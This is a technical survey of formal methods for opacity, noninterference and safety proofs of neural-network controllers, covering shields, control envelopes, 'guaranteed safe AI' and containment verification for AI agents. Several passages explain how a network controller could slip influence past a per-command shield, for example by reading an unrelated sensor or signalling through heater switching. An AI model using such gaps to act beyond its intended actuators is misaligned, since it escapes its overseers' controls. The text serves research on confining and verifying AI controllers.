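Consider a single heated room whose temperature x is measured relative to outdoors. In each step the room keeps nine-tenths of its warmth and a heater adds u:

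x(t + 1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), with 0 ≤ u ≤ 1.

The room starts between 0 and 6 degrees. A start above 5 is secret, perhaps because it means that someone was there. Exact opacity fails because the observer has a thermometer in the room, and a first reading of 5.001 reveals the secret, but the room is opaque with δ = 1. For a run that starts at 6, the matching run starts at 5 and uses the same heater commands. The gap between them is 1 degree at first and shrinks by a tenth in each step. No smaller δ works, because every non-secret start is at least 1 degree away from 6.

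The tolerance has to reflect the sensor's systematic error, not its random error, which an observer can average away over many readings.

### Replacing the plant with a finite system

One way to prove approximate opacity is to replace the plant with a finite system that a program can search. Yin and Zamani found that the usual relations between a system and its approximation do not preserve opacity, so they defined a stricter one. It pairs states of the plant with states of the finite system under four conditions:

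- Every secret starting state of the plant has a secret partner in the finite system.
- Every non-secret starting state of the finite system has a non-secret partner in the plant.
- The outputs of partners differ by at most ε.
- Whenever either partner moves, the other can move to a partner of the new state.

If the finite system is (δ − 2ε)-approximate opaque, the plant is δ-approximate opaque. For every secret run of the plant, the finite system has a secret run within ε of it. Because the finite system is opaque, it also has a non-secret run within δ − 2ε of that secret run. By the second and fourth conditions, the plant has a non-secret run within ε of the finite system's non-secret run, so the plant's secret and non-secret runs are within δ of each other. In the survey *Secure-by-Construction Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), δ describes the precision of the observer's sensor,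 and ε describes the distance between the two systems.

To build the finite system, Yin and Zamani round states and inputs to a grid. The plant has to be incrementally stable, meaning that runs with the same inputs converge, so that rounding errors don't accumulate. In the heated room, suppose a state and its partner on the grid are ε apart. After one step they are at most 0.9ε + μ + η apart, where μ is the error from rounding the input and η is the error from rounding the new state. The distance stays within ε if μ + η ≤ 0.1ε. With ε = 0.1, a spacing of 0.005 degrees is fine enough for both, and 2,001 grid points cover temperatures from 0 to 10.

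This finite system is opaque with a tolerance of 1 but no lower, so the theorem proves only that the room is opaque with a tolerance of 1.2. A finer grid would bring the proven tolerance closer to 1.

The search takes a lot of computation. For each run of the finite system, the program tracks the set of states that other runs with similar outputs could be in. In the worst case it has to consider every subset of the states, and the number of subsets of 2,001 states has more than 600 digits. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of plant variables.

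### A function that separates safe pairs from forbidden ones

Liu and Zamani (2021), in *Verification of Approximate Opacity via Barrier Certificates*, avoid the grid. They put two copies of the plant side by side, as in self-composition, and look for a function B of both states, called a barrier certificate. In a slightly simplified form, its conditions are:

1. B(x, x̂) ≤ 0 for every starting pair, meaning a secret start x and a non-secret start x̂ whose outputs are within δ.
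2. B(x, x̂) > 0 for every forbidden pair, meaning one whose outputs are more than δ apart.
3. For every pair (x, x̂) and every input u to the first copy, there is an input û to the second copy for which B does not increase in the next step.

A pair that starts with B at or below zero can then always be kept there, so it never becomes forbidden. If every secret initial state also has a non-secret initial state within δ, the system is δ-approximate opaque.

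For the heated room, B = (x − x̂)² − 1 is a certificate. It is at most zero when the temperatures are within a degree and positive otherwise. Choosing û = u changes it to 0.81(x − x̂)² − 1, which is never larger. This proves opacity with a tolerance of exactly 1, without any rounding.

For larger plants, a computer has to find B. If the plant's equations are polynomials, one can look for a polynomial B by requiring an expression for each condition to be a sum of squares, and therefore never negative. Semidefinite programming can solve such problems. If the solver finds nothing, the system may still be opaque, because it might have a certificate of higher degree or no certificate of this kind at all.

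Liu and Zamani's first example is a vehicle, described by its position and speed, on a road of length 10. It starts at rest, and a start in the first tenth of the road is secret. The observer measures position with a tolerance of 1. The solver found a quadratic certificate and a formula for û. However, for two vehicles at rest one unit apart, the printed formula requires an acceleration more than ten times the permitted maximum of 0.05. The conclusion still holds, because two vehicles that start at rest and accelerate equally stay the same distance apart, and the one in front can brake near the end of the road.

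In the second example, which has two rooms, the secret is whether room 1 started above 21.5 degrees, and the observer measures room 2 with a tolerance of 1 degree. The secret does not leak, although Liu and Zamani conclude that it does, using a second kind of certificate meant to prove that a system is not opaque. Both rooms start between 21 and 22 degrees, so every secret start has a non-secret one with the same temperature in room 2 and a difference of little more than half a degree in room 1. If the heaters do the same in both runs, the larger of the two temperature differences cannot grow, so the difference in room 2 always stays below the observer's tolerance. The printed conditions for the solver compare the temperatures of room 1, which the observer cannot see.

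### "For all" and "there exists"

In *Verification of Hyperproperties for Uncertain Dynamical Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021), Anand, Murali and colleagues extended certificates from opacity to any property written in HyperLTL, a logic that combines statements about time with "for all runs" and "there exists a run". They translate the negation of the property into an automaton that accepts exactly the combinations of runs that violate the property. A certificate proves that once one condition has held, another never will, which can rule out a step that a violation would need. The property holds if certificates block every route to acceptance.

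The third condition on B must hold for every u and every û if the property is about all pairs of runs, but only for every u and some û if the property is opacity. Anand and colleagues describe the difference as a game in which one player chooses the "for all" inputs and tries to break the property, while the other chooses the "there exists" inputs and tries to keep it true.

"There exists" makes the problem harder because the solver has to find a rule for choosing û as well as the function B. The rule also has to choose û step by step, whereas the definition of opacity lets the matching run depend on the whole first run, including its future. Suppose a secret start gives the reading 0 and then, depending on an input, either 1 or −1. Two non-secret starts also give 0, but one is always followed by 1 and the other always by −1. Every secret run has an exact match, so the system is opaque. Yet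 no certificate exists for any tolerance below 2, because the matching start has to be chosen before the input determines which one matches.

The difference also affects how hard finite systems are to check. The overview *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) attributes the PSPACE-hardness of checking opacity to the combination of "for all" with "there exists". Checking a property of all pairs requires only a search through pairs of states. The finite version of the heated room has about four million pairs, which a computer can search easily.

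Anand and colleagues report computing times for one problem of each kind. The "there exists" problem is again a vehicle with a secret starting position, but this time the observer measures speed, with a tolerance of 0.15. Finding a certificate took about 35 seconds. In the "for all" problem, which has one variable, a thermostat should keep a room between 20 and 25 degrees whenever the temperature starts within half a degree of 21. Finding a certificate for this problem took about 19 seconds.

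These cases are too easy to show how well the method would work on a realistic plant. For the vehicle, one can match any secret start with a non-secret start at the same speed and copy the acceleration. The two speeds then stay identical, so even an observer with a perfect sensor learns nothing as long as neither vehicle reaches the end of the road.

Larger plants are much harder to certify because the certificate is a function of two copies of every variable. A polynomial certificate of degree 4 has 70 coefficients for a plant with two variables and 10,626 for a plant with ten. Yin's overview presents barrier methods as a way to avoid the heavy computation that grids require, and reports extensions to networks of smaller systems and to plants known only from data. It still lists computational scalability and the accuracy of approximations as open problems for continuous systems. Yin also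 calls for standard benchmarks for opacity in general.

### A tolerance for influence

The comparison of two runs also works when the question is influence instead of secrecy. Let s again be the source and b all the other inputs together with the initial state. Noninterference up to a tolerance δ requires that, at every moment,

|y(s, b) − y(s′, b)| ≤ δ for all s, s′ and b.

This is a "for all" property, so there is no need to find a matching run. The starting pairs are now pairs of identical states, and the forbidden pairs are those whose protected variables are more than δ apart. Both copies receive the same b, and B must stay at or below zero whatever the two sources do.

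In the two rooms with k = 0.1 and h = 1 per hour, let the heater command be anywhere between −1 and 1 degrees per hour. Let e₁ and e₂ be the differences in temperature between two runs that start from the same state, and w the difference between their heater commands, which is at most 2 in size. Then

e₁′ = −1.1e₁ + 0.1e₂ + w

e₂′ = 0.1e₁ − 1.1e₂.

Let B be the larger of 6|e₁|/11 and 6|e₂|, minus 1. B is at most zero exactly when |e₁| ≤ 11/6 and |e₂| ≤ 1/6. Within this rectangle, when e₁ = 11/6, its rate of change is at most −12.1/6 + 0.1/6 + 2 = 0, and when e₂ = 1/6, its rate is at most 1.1/6 − 1.1/6 = 0. By symmetry, the same argument applies at the negative limits, so the difference can never leave the rectangle. The temperature of room 2 therefore differs by at most a sixth of a degree between any two heater command signals.

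That equals the worst-case gain of 1/12 times the largest difference between commands, so the certificate gives nothing new for this plant. Certificates are more useful for nonlinear plants, which have no general formula for the gain.

Liu, Zamani, and Anand and colleagues require that B never increase. This B would fail that condition because it starts at −1 and rises as soon as the two commands differ. No useful polynomial can satisfy the condition here, because suitable commands can steer the difference away from zero and back, and a function that never increases would have to stay constant around that loop. The proof needs only the weaker condition that B stays at or below zero once it is there. Applying the published methods to a source that keeps acting would require a condition of this weaker kind.

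Some definitions of noninterference have a "there exists" form rather than a "for all" form. Anand and colleagues cite one that requires every run to have a matching run with the same public values and dummy values in place of the secrets. This variant has the same difficulties as opacity and, as a definition of confinement, the same weakness as nondeducibility.

### Random disturbances

The certificates above ignore how likely each disturbance is, so a single very unlikely run can refute a property. In *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead prove that a property holds with at least a given probability over a fixed number of steps. Their method covers opacity and detectability, which requires that an observer can locate the state to within some distance.

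The first run has random disturbances with a known distribution. An imaginary player chooses the disturbances of the second run one step at a time, after seeing the first run so far. The player tries to make the property true if it is a "there exists" property such as opacity, and false if it is a "for all" property such as detectability. The certificate gives a lower bound on the probability that the property holds.

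For "there exists" properties this is sound, because any run that the player constructs is a match. The theorem for "for all" properties has a gap, because the player must choose each step of the other run without knowing the given run's later steps. Suppose each run sets one bit at random in the first step and another in the second, and the property is that no other run's first bit equals the given run's second bit. This property is never true, because some possible run always has the matching first bit. But the player must fix the other run's first bit before the given run's second bit is known, and so guesses right only half the time. The theorem would then give a probability of one half instead of zero.

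Whether this matters for influence depends on what the second run represents. A player who chooses step by step is a fair model of an attacker inside the plant, who cannot see future disturbances either. But an observer works out afterwards which other runs could have produced the same readings, so every possible run counts.

Cui and colleagues test the method on a system with one variable,

x(t + 1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t),

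where w is normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, cut off at ±1.2. The system starts between −2 and 2 and runs for ten steps. The observer sees x² with a tolerance of 0.5 and has to locate the final state to within 0.8. The certificate gives a probability of at least 4.09 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent in simulations.

Both figures are low because x and −x give the same reading. The observer can succeed only if every state that would give a similar final reading is close to the true one, so x must end within about 0.09 of zero. A run that starts at zero has about an 8 per cent chance of ending in that range, which agrees with the simulations.

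The certificate is a neural network with three hidden layers, trained on 100,000 pairs of runs. Cui and colleagues checked its conditions on a grid with 50 points in each dimension and found no violations, which is good evidence but not a proof, because the conditions could fail between grid points. They report no computing time and acknowledge that such certificates remain very hard to construct in practice. Sum-of-squares methods would give a formal guarantee, but they scale poorly and handle random disturbances badly.

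### Sampling instead of proving

In *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, Ahmadian and Torfah (2026) estimate a property from sampled runs instead of using certificates. Their logic, QHL, replaces "for all" and "there exists" with measures such as the maximum, minimum and average over runs. For example, a QHL formula can measure how easily an attacker could guess a password by averaging each guess's success over users' passwords, then taking the maximum over guesses. The method assumes that a Markov chain can model the system's observable behaviour, but it needs only samples, not the system's equations.

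Ahmadian and Torfah estimate averages using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. About 26,500 independent runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence, regardless of the number of variables in the plant. Maxima require a different method, so for these they use extreme value theory, which estimates the largest possible value from the largest values in the sample. They tested a prototype on problems from quantitative information flow.

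One of their example formulas is meant to express probabilistic noninterference, which requires that the distribution of public outputs not depend on the secret. For each of two runs with the same public inputs, the formula calculates the probability that another run with those inputs gives the same output as that run. It then takes the largest difference between the two probabilities over all such pairs of runs.

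As printed, this formula does not measure interference. A program that prints a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, scores 0 because both outputs have probability one half, even though it leaks the whole secret. A program that ignores the secret and prints 0 nine times out of ten scores 0.8. A correct formula would compare the probability of the same output under two different secrets. QHL can express this comparison by using a third run to fix the output.

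With that correction, the logic could measure how much a controller's commands change the distribution of a protected variable. The maximum over commands would be the hard part to estimate, because a sample can miss a rare but harmful case. If one sampled run in a million contains a command that causes serious harm, 26,500 runs have less than a 3 per cent chance of including one.

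## What safety proofs for learned controllers establish, up to 2026

Researchers can prove theorems about a plant even when its controller is a trained neural network. Most of these theorems concern safety, for example that a train stops before the end of its permitted track or that two aircraft do not collide. The proof methods either restrict the network's commands while it runs or check its responses in advance.

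### A test on every command

The train model that Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start from closely resembles the car that must stop before an obstacle. A train at position x with speed v must stop by position e. It can accelerate at A or brake at B, and its controller acts at least once every T seconds. Braking is always allowed, but accelerating is allowed only if

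x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The first three terms give the train's position after T seconds of acceleration, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. Such a set of permitted commands is a control envelope. The safety proof uses the invariant x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means the train still has room to stop.

As with the car, the proof covers every way of choosing among the permitted commands. A shield applies the envelope to a real controller. Its monitor tests each command the network proposes, and a fallback, here full braking, replaces any that fails. The theorem holds even if the network is badly trained or malicious, because it depends only on the plant behaving as the model describes and on the shield working correctly.

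### Shields that learn about the plant

A fixed shield must be safe for the worst plant its designer considers possible, which can make it very cautious. Feng and colleagues instead prove safety once for a family of plants, with bounds on the unknown quantities as parameters. Their shield then tightens those bounds as measurements arrive.

In one model, a command u produces an acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. Suppose θ is 1, φ is at most 2, and the strongest braking command is −4 metres per second squared. The shield can guarantee braking at only 2 metres per second squared, so a train moving at 10 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop. If a sensor measures the acceleration with normal noise of standard deviation 0.5, then after 100 independent measurements there is a one-in-a-million chance that φ is more than 0.24 above its average estimate. If that estimate is zero,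 the braking rate guaranteed with this chance of error rises to 3.76, and the stopping distance falls to 13.3 metres.

Each such estimate uses up part of a safety budget ε, the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. Feng and colleagues prove that the shielded system stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. A learned policy can decide when to use the budget and which measurements to average. It receives the location of each measurement but not the value, so that it cannot select only favourable measurements.

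They trained agents on four simulated tasks, one of them under two conditions. The return is the total reward an agent earned after training:

| Task | Training crashes without a shield | Return without a shield | Return with an adaptive shield | Return with a fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 110.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensor | 102.7 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
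| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 94.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 325.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The shielded agents never crashed during or after training, and shielding added at most 15 per cent to the running time. The theorem predicts no crashes in simulators that fit its assumptions, so this result is little evidence of how well the models fit real trains. The returns are more informative because they show that adapting the bounds recovers much of the performance lost with a fixed shield.

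### Computing the envelope

An expert has to write the envelope for an adaptive shield. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that computes envelopes automatically by treating control as a game between the controller and its environment. The algorithm works backwards from the goal and finds, for each point in the game, a set of states from which the controller can still win. The controller may then take any action that leads to one of these states.

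In the running example, the controller must keep x positive. In each round, it can either add the current value of a to v any number of times, or subtract 1 from v and choose a new a. The environment then lets x change at the rate v for any length of time. If v were negative, x would eventually fall below zero. The controller may therefore subtract only if v is at least 1, and may choose the first option only if v is already nonnegative or a is positive.

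Loops are the difficult part because the algorithm has to guess an invariant for each one. It checks every guess before using it, so a bad guess slows the algorithm but cannot produce an unsafe envelope.

The method solved five new problems in 21 to 233 seconds, including highway driving behind a car that may brake suddenly. Two earlier tools, CESAR and NYCS, could solve none of them. On eight of CESAR's benchmarks, the method took 12 to 311 seconds, about as long as CESAR. On 25 problems in which a quadcopter had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, it solved 17 and ran out of time on the other eight, while NYCS solved all 25.

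Kabra and colleagues want envelopes to be as permissive as possible, so that a controller can also pursue "additional, unmodeled and possibly changing secondary goals". This makes sense if the only requirement is to win the game, but it works against confinement, because a wider envelope gives the controller more ways to affect the plant.

### Checking the network in advance

A shield has to run for as long as the controller does. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, remove that need by proving that the network never issues a command the shield would reject. They start from an envelope that someone has already proved safe, with an invariant I and a monitor M. For a network N, it is then enough to prove that

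I(x) implies M(x, N(x)) for every input x.

This formula contains no differential equations, so a tool for analysing networks can check it. The envelope's safety proof, which covers unlimited time, then also applies to the plant under the network's control.

The formula is still hard to check because it usually contains products of variables, such as the squared speed in a stopping distance, and most network-checking tools accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues first replace the nonlinear conditions with linear approximations. If the tool reports a violation, they check it against the exact conditions. The method works well for networks built from ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, because such a network is linear within each of many regions.

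The main case study is a set of neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each has 270 ReLUs, the largest size verified in the study. When the other aircraft flies level, the networks are safe after a previous advisory not to climb or not to descend, and each proof took about 20 minutes. After any of the six other previous advisories, they are unsafe, with 5,259 to 49,428 counterexample regions. In one counterexample, the network advises a climb and then a descent, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. The results exclude cases where the network reports no conflict.

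Another network steered a simulated airship through random wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space. Testing alone would probably have missed this because the dangerous gusts were unlikely.

The proofs by Teuber and colleagues treat the network as an exact mathematical function, but in practice it runs as code with rounding errors. In *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2026), Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues address a related gap by combining logics for different programming languages. In their case study, a Java program controls a car approaching a stop sign, and the proof covers both Java's integer arithmetic and the car's differential equations. The program is hand-written, so the result does not yet apply to networks. They note that dynamic logic can also express secure information flow, but their case study concerns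 safety.

### Two safe runs that end 84 metres apart

A car is moving at 10 metres per second, 100 metres from an obstacle. It can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared or brake at 4, and its controller acts once a second. Accelerating for a second and then braking to a stop would take 10 + 1 + 12²/8 = 29 metres, so the envelope allows either command.

| | Brake | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed after one second | 6 m/s | 12 m/s |
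| Distance covered after one second | 8 m | 11 m |
| Final position, if the controller repeats the command while allowed and then brakes | 12.5 m | 96.5 m |

The accelerating car passes the test four times. By then it has covered 56 metres and is moving at 18 metres per second. If it accelerated for another second, it would need 125 metres in total to stop, so the shield makes it brake. It stops 3.5 metres before the obstacle. The same theorem proves that this run and the run of the car that braked at once are both safe, although the accelerating car stops 84 metres farther on.

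The theorem allows unintended influences on the car's position as well as the controller's intended one. For example, the network could read the cabin thermometer and accelerate when the cabin is warm but brake when it is cold. The cabin temperature would then determine where the car stops, which is the influence Xiang and colleagues wanted to rule out. The shield would allow either command at the start because both pass the test.

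A shield that judges each command only by the car's position and speed cannot stop the temperature from influencing the car's motion, unless it permits just one command in each state and so leaves the network nothing to decide. As with any test of single runs, a shield that accepts both a network that always brakes and one that accelerates whenever it can must also accept a network that uses the temperature to choose between them. Withholding the thermometer reading from the network is simpler, although other inputs, such as the battery's charge, may still depend on the temperature.

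Checking the network in advance has the same limitation. A network that passes the check refines the envelope, and refinement preserves safety but not necessarily noninterference.

In Kabra and colleagues' model of a surgical robot, the controller scales the tool's movement by a factor g to keep the tool inside a boundary. Setting g to zero is always safe because the tool stays where it is, so the most permissive envelope lets the controller ignore the surgeon's hand completely.

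A safety theorem does limit influence, but crudely. If it proves that room 2 always stays between 20 and 25 degrees, then room 2's temperatures in any two runs differ by at most 5 degrees, which is noninterference up to a tolerance of 5 degrees. Proving a narrower range would tighten the limit, but the range must also cover changes caused by sunshine and open windows, so it may have to be wide even if the heater in room 1 has no effect on room 2. The theorem gives no limit on variables that the safety condition does not restrict, directly or indirectly.

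### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed in 2024 to extend this kind of proof to AI systems in general, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The train is a small example, with its equations as the world model, x ≤ e as the specification, and a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X as the verifier.

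The world model is the hardest part to scale up. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach as a research direction but notes that such models remain hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that can also be formally analyzed.

ARIA, a British public research funder, has pursued the idea since 2024 in a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally directed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that general AI models had improved so quickly that the programme would stop investing in specialised ones and expand its mathematical tools instead. The change moved £18 million to the tools. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that international agreement to deploy powerful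 AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its applications will focus first on cybersecurity.

The revised plan still covers neural controllers. Ammann doubts that anyone can find a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and suggests having an AI search for certificates that a small trusted program then checks.

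One kind of specification in the plan resembles noninterference. It limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Like Goguen and Meseguer's definition, it compares what happens with the system's actions to what happens without them, but it considers only harmful outcomes, and only their total probability. Suppose a river floods one village in one year out of a hundred, and a controller diverts the water so that it floods another village equally often instead. The total probability of a flood does not change, although a different village now floods. A separate limit for each village would detect the change.

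For AI agents that act through software, *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a guarantee much like a shield's. Whichever action the AI chooses from those its interface offers, the software around it produces only effects that comply with a policy. The proof is written in Dafny, a language for machine-checked proofs, and covers PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The policy is a condition on single steps, so it cannot express noninterference. The guarantee also assumes that every external effect passes through the interface as a recorded event. As with a separation kernel, such a proof could cover the commands sent to the heater in room 1 but not the heat that crosses the wall.

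### Noninterference with a learned controller

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published proof of noninterference, opacity or a similar property for a learned controller together with a continuous plant. Some researchers use such properties as goals when computing or training policies, but training a policy towards a property does not by itself prove that the policy has it. *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025) computes policies for agents on a grid. In one task, two agents follow different plans to a target while always staying in the same region as each other, so that an observer who sees only regions cannot tell the plans apart. *HypRL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to hyperproperties, and *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies it to opacity.

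The closest result concerns a network without a plant. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, applies the usual definition to a network N, requiring that

N(p, s) = N(p, s′) for all p, s and s′,

where p is the public part of the input and s and s′ are two values of the secret part. Self-composition works here too, because existing tools for comparing networks can check whether the two copies always agree.

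Wurm proves that the problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A pair of inputs that violates the property is easy to check, but no known method can efficiently rule out such pairs in every case. The problem remains co-NP-complete even if all the inputs are secret, in which case the question is whether the network's output is constant.

Wurm also calls exact noninterference the wrong specification for a trained network. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will usually depend slightly on the secret. Wurm places the version that allows small effects one level higher in complexity, because it adds a "there exists" to the "for all". But a simpler version, which requires N(p, s) and N(p, s′) to differ by at most δ in every output, adds only linear inequalities. By Wurm's general lemma, its complexity level is no higher than that of the exact property.

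Wurm's exact check could be combined with Xiang and colleagues' method to cover a plant. Suppose a network without memory computes a car's acceleration from its speed, its distance to an obstacle and the cabin temperature. If the network passes the check with the temperature as the secret, two runs with the same speed and distance receive the same acceleration. Their speeds and distances then stay equal, as in the proof for the hand-written controller, provided that the temperature does not affect the car's motion in any other way.

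This argument fails if the check allows even a small difference. Suppose it allows the accelerations to differ by 0.01 metres per second squared. After one second, the speeds may differ by 0.01 metres per second, so the public inputs are no longer equal and the check no longer applies. A network whose output changes sharply with speed might then brake in one run and accelerate in the other. A proof would also have to bound how strongly the network reacts to small changes in speed and distance, and how much the plant amplifies or damps the resulting differences.

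## Stating that a controller acts only through its intended actuators

A proof of confinement does not have to analyse the network at all. It can replace the controller with one that may issue any permitted command at any time. For the heater in room 1, with commands between −1 and 1 degrees per hour, the program is

(u := \*; ?(−1 ≤ u ≤ 1); plant)\*

This program allows any values of u over time that a thermostat, a trained network or an attacker could produce. A statement about every pair of its runs therefore applies to every pair of controllers, including those that react to the temperature.

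The replacement also lets Xiang and colleagues' combined program cover two controllers that act at different times. It would otherwise exclude such pairs, because both copies must run the plant for the same time in each cycle. If one controller acts after 3 seconds and the other after 4, one can split both runs at 3 and at 4 seconds and have whichever controller is idle at each split set u to the value it already has. This works as long as the model sets no minimum time between commands.

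The proof may fail even though the actual controller is harmless, for example because it never switches the heater on. The proof also requires something outside the controller, such as a shield or the heater's maximum power, to enforce the limits on u.

Confinement can then mean at least five different things:

| Name | What must be true | In the two rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Write confinement | the software changes only u and its own memory | true if the operating system enforces it |
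| Strict noninterference | no choice of u affects the protected variable | false for x₂ |
| Route policy | the software influences everything else only by way of the heater | true, whatever happens to room 2 |
| Bounded influence | for any two courses of u, the protected variable differs by at most δ up to time T | true for x₂ if δ is large enough |
| Preserved predicate | u does not affect whether a condition on the protected variable holds | depends on how close room 2 is to the limit |

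### What a separation kernel can prove

Separation kernels provide write confinement. Rushby's *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999) states that when aircraft functions share a computer, software in one partition must not change another partition's software or private data, or command its private actuators.

Di Vito (1998), in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, proved a theorem of this kind and checked it with the theorem prover PVS. In the model, a run is a list w of commands from several applications. Each command reads some locations, computes a result and writes it to other locations. Sensors and actuators also count as locations. Let D(w) be the list of results from running w, and let Kₐ keep only the entries that belong to application a. If every command uses only locations allocated to its own application, then

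Kₐ(D(w)) = D(Kₐ(w)) for every application a.

Each application thus computes the same results on the shared computer as it would alone.

In Di Vito's example, two applications each read a sensor, add one and send the result to an actuator. By mistake, both store their result in the same location. The first reads 7 and stores 8. Before it can send this value, the second reads 12 and stores 13, so the first sends 13 to its actuator. Running alone, it would have sent 8, so the equation fails.

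The sensor readings 7 and 12 are the same on both sides of the equation. Using the same readings is reasonable for testing a kernel, but it leaves out the plant. Suppose one application controls the heater in room 1 and another controls a device in room 2. If the heater also warms room 2, the second application reads a higher temperature and may issue a different command. The theorem still holds, because the second application would have issued the same command on its own computer with the same readings. Di Vito accepts such indirect communication under controlled conditions and calls strict noninterference too strong a requirement for avionics.

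Controllers on separate computers can still influence each other through the physical system they control. Rushby quotes an account of airliners in which the autothrottle controlled engine thrust and the autopilot controlled pitch, each on its own computer. Thrust and pitch affect each other through the aircraft's motion, so the two systems constantly disturbed each other, especially in turbulence. Newer aircraft reduced the problem, partly by making the autothrottle respond much more weakly. Rushby blames a lack of coordination between the two functions, which stronger separation would not have fixed.

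The other four statements still depend on write confinement, because it justifies modelling an unknown controller as u := \*. If the software could also write to the memory of room 2's controller, u := \* would omit that effect.

Strict noninterference also covers the plant. Depending on the model, one can prove it with a dependency graph, the derivative test or self-composition. The property fails for x₂ if heat crosses the wall and nothing exactly cancels its effect.

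Rushby, in *Composition of Critical Properties*, observes that in most systems almost every component can indirectly affect every other, and recommends focusing on direct interactions. An intransitive policy specifies which direct interactions are allowed.

### Influence only by way of the heater

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) uses the example of a device that encrypts messages. Plain messages arrive on its red side. Their bodies pass through an encryption unit and their headers through a bypass, and both leave on the black side for the network. The red side has to affect the black side, so strict noninterference is the wrong requirement. The designer wants the red side to affect the black side only through the encryption unit or the bypass.

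A policy expresses this as a graph of domains, the parts of a system that act or observe. An arrow from one domain to another means that the first may directly influence the second. Here arrows lead from red to the encryption unit and the bypass, and from both to black, but no arrow leads directly from red to black. The policy is intransitive because permission for each of two steps does not imply permission for going directly from the first domain to the last.

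Goguen and Meseguer's test would delete every red action and require black's observations to stay the same. Rushby adopts a correction by Haigh and Young, which keeps a red action if a suitable action by an intermediary follows it.

Van der Meyden argues that this correction still permits flows it should forbid. Suppose two senders act one after the other, each with its own encryption unit, and then both units transmit. The correction allows information about which sender acted first to reach the network, although neither unit has it.

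Eggert and van der Meyden (2018), in *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, restate van der Meyden's stronger definition, called TA-security. For each domain u, it keeps a record R of everything the policy allows u to know. The record starts empty. When domain v performs an action a after a sequence α,

R_u(αa) = (R_u(α), R_v(α), a) if the policy has an arrow from v to u

R_u(αa) = R_u(α) if it has none.

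Agent u may learn that action a happened, along with everything agent v was allowed to know at the time. A system is TA-secure if u sees the same thing after any two action sequences that give u the same record.

Let r be a red action and e an action of the encryption unit. After r and then e, black's record is (∅, (∅, ∅, r), e), where ∅ is the empty record. This record contains r, so black's observations may depend on r. After e and then r, the record is (∅, ∅, e), so they must not. In the example with two senders, the network's record is the same whichever sender acts first, so TA-security requires that the network's observations not depend on the order.

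The usual proof method, unwinding, replaces this statement about whole sequences with conditions on single steps. One condition is that an action by a domain with no arrow to u does not change u's observations.

To apply the definition to the two rooms, we give each room a thermostat and a device. The definition requires a deterministic system in which one domain acts at a time, so we treat the plant as a separate domain that evolves in short steps. Eggert and van der Meyden suggest a similar extra domain, with arrows to all the others, for a system's internal steps. Here the arrows run from each thermostat to its device, from each device to the plant, and from the plant back to both thermostats, with no direct arrow between the thermostats.

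Suppose the first thermostat issues a command c, its heater applies the command in an action a, and the plant evolves in a step p. The second thermostat's record is then

(∅, (∅, (∅, ∅, c), a), p).

The record contains c, so the policy allows the second thermostat to learn the first one's command and respond to it in any way. The first thermostat could even send messages by switching its heater on and off. Leaving out the arrow between the thermostats forbids only routes that avoid the plant, such as shared memory.

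The route policy is the most literal version of "acts only through its intended actuators", but it does not limit what the actuators do. Rushby similarly treats what the encryption unit must do as a separate problem.

The policy can be a little more specific if each room is a domain, with an arrow from the heater to room 1 but none to room 2. The heater may then affect room 2 only by warming room 1, and a duct that carried warm air straight to room 2 would violate the policy. But the arrow from room 1 to room 2 has to stay, because one of Rushby's conditions for enforcing a policy through access control requires an arrow from one domain to another if the first can alter a location that the second can observe. Room 1 alters x₁, and the equation for x₂ uses it. Treating the rooms as separate domains also means updating them in turn, which only approximates equations that act on both at once.

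### Limits on the amount and on the outcome

Bounded influence is noninterference up to a tolerance δ, with a time limit T added. For a linear plant, one finds δ by integrating |Ce^(At)E| up to T instead of to infinity and multiplying by the largest difference between two commands. In the two rooms with k = 0.1 and h = 1, that difference is 2, and the bound on x₂ in degrees is

(1 − e^(−T)) − (1 − e^(−1.2T))/1.2.

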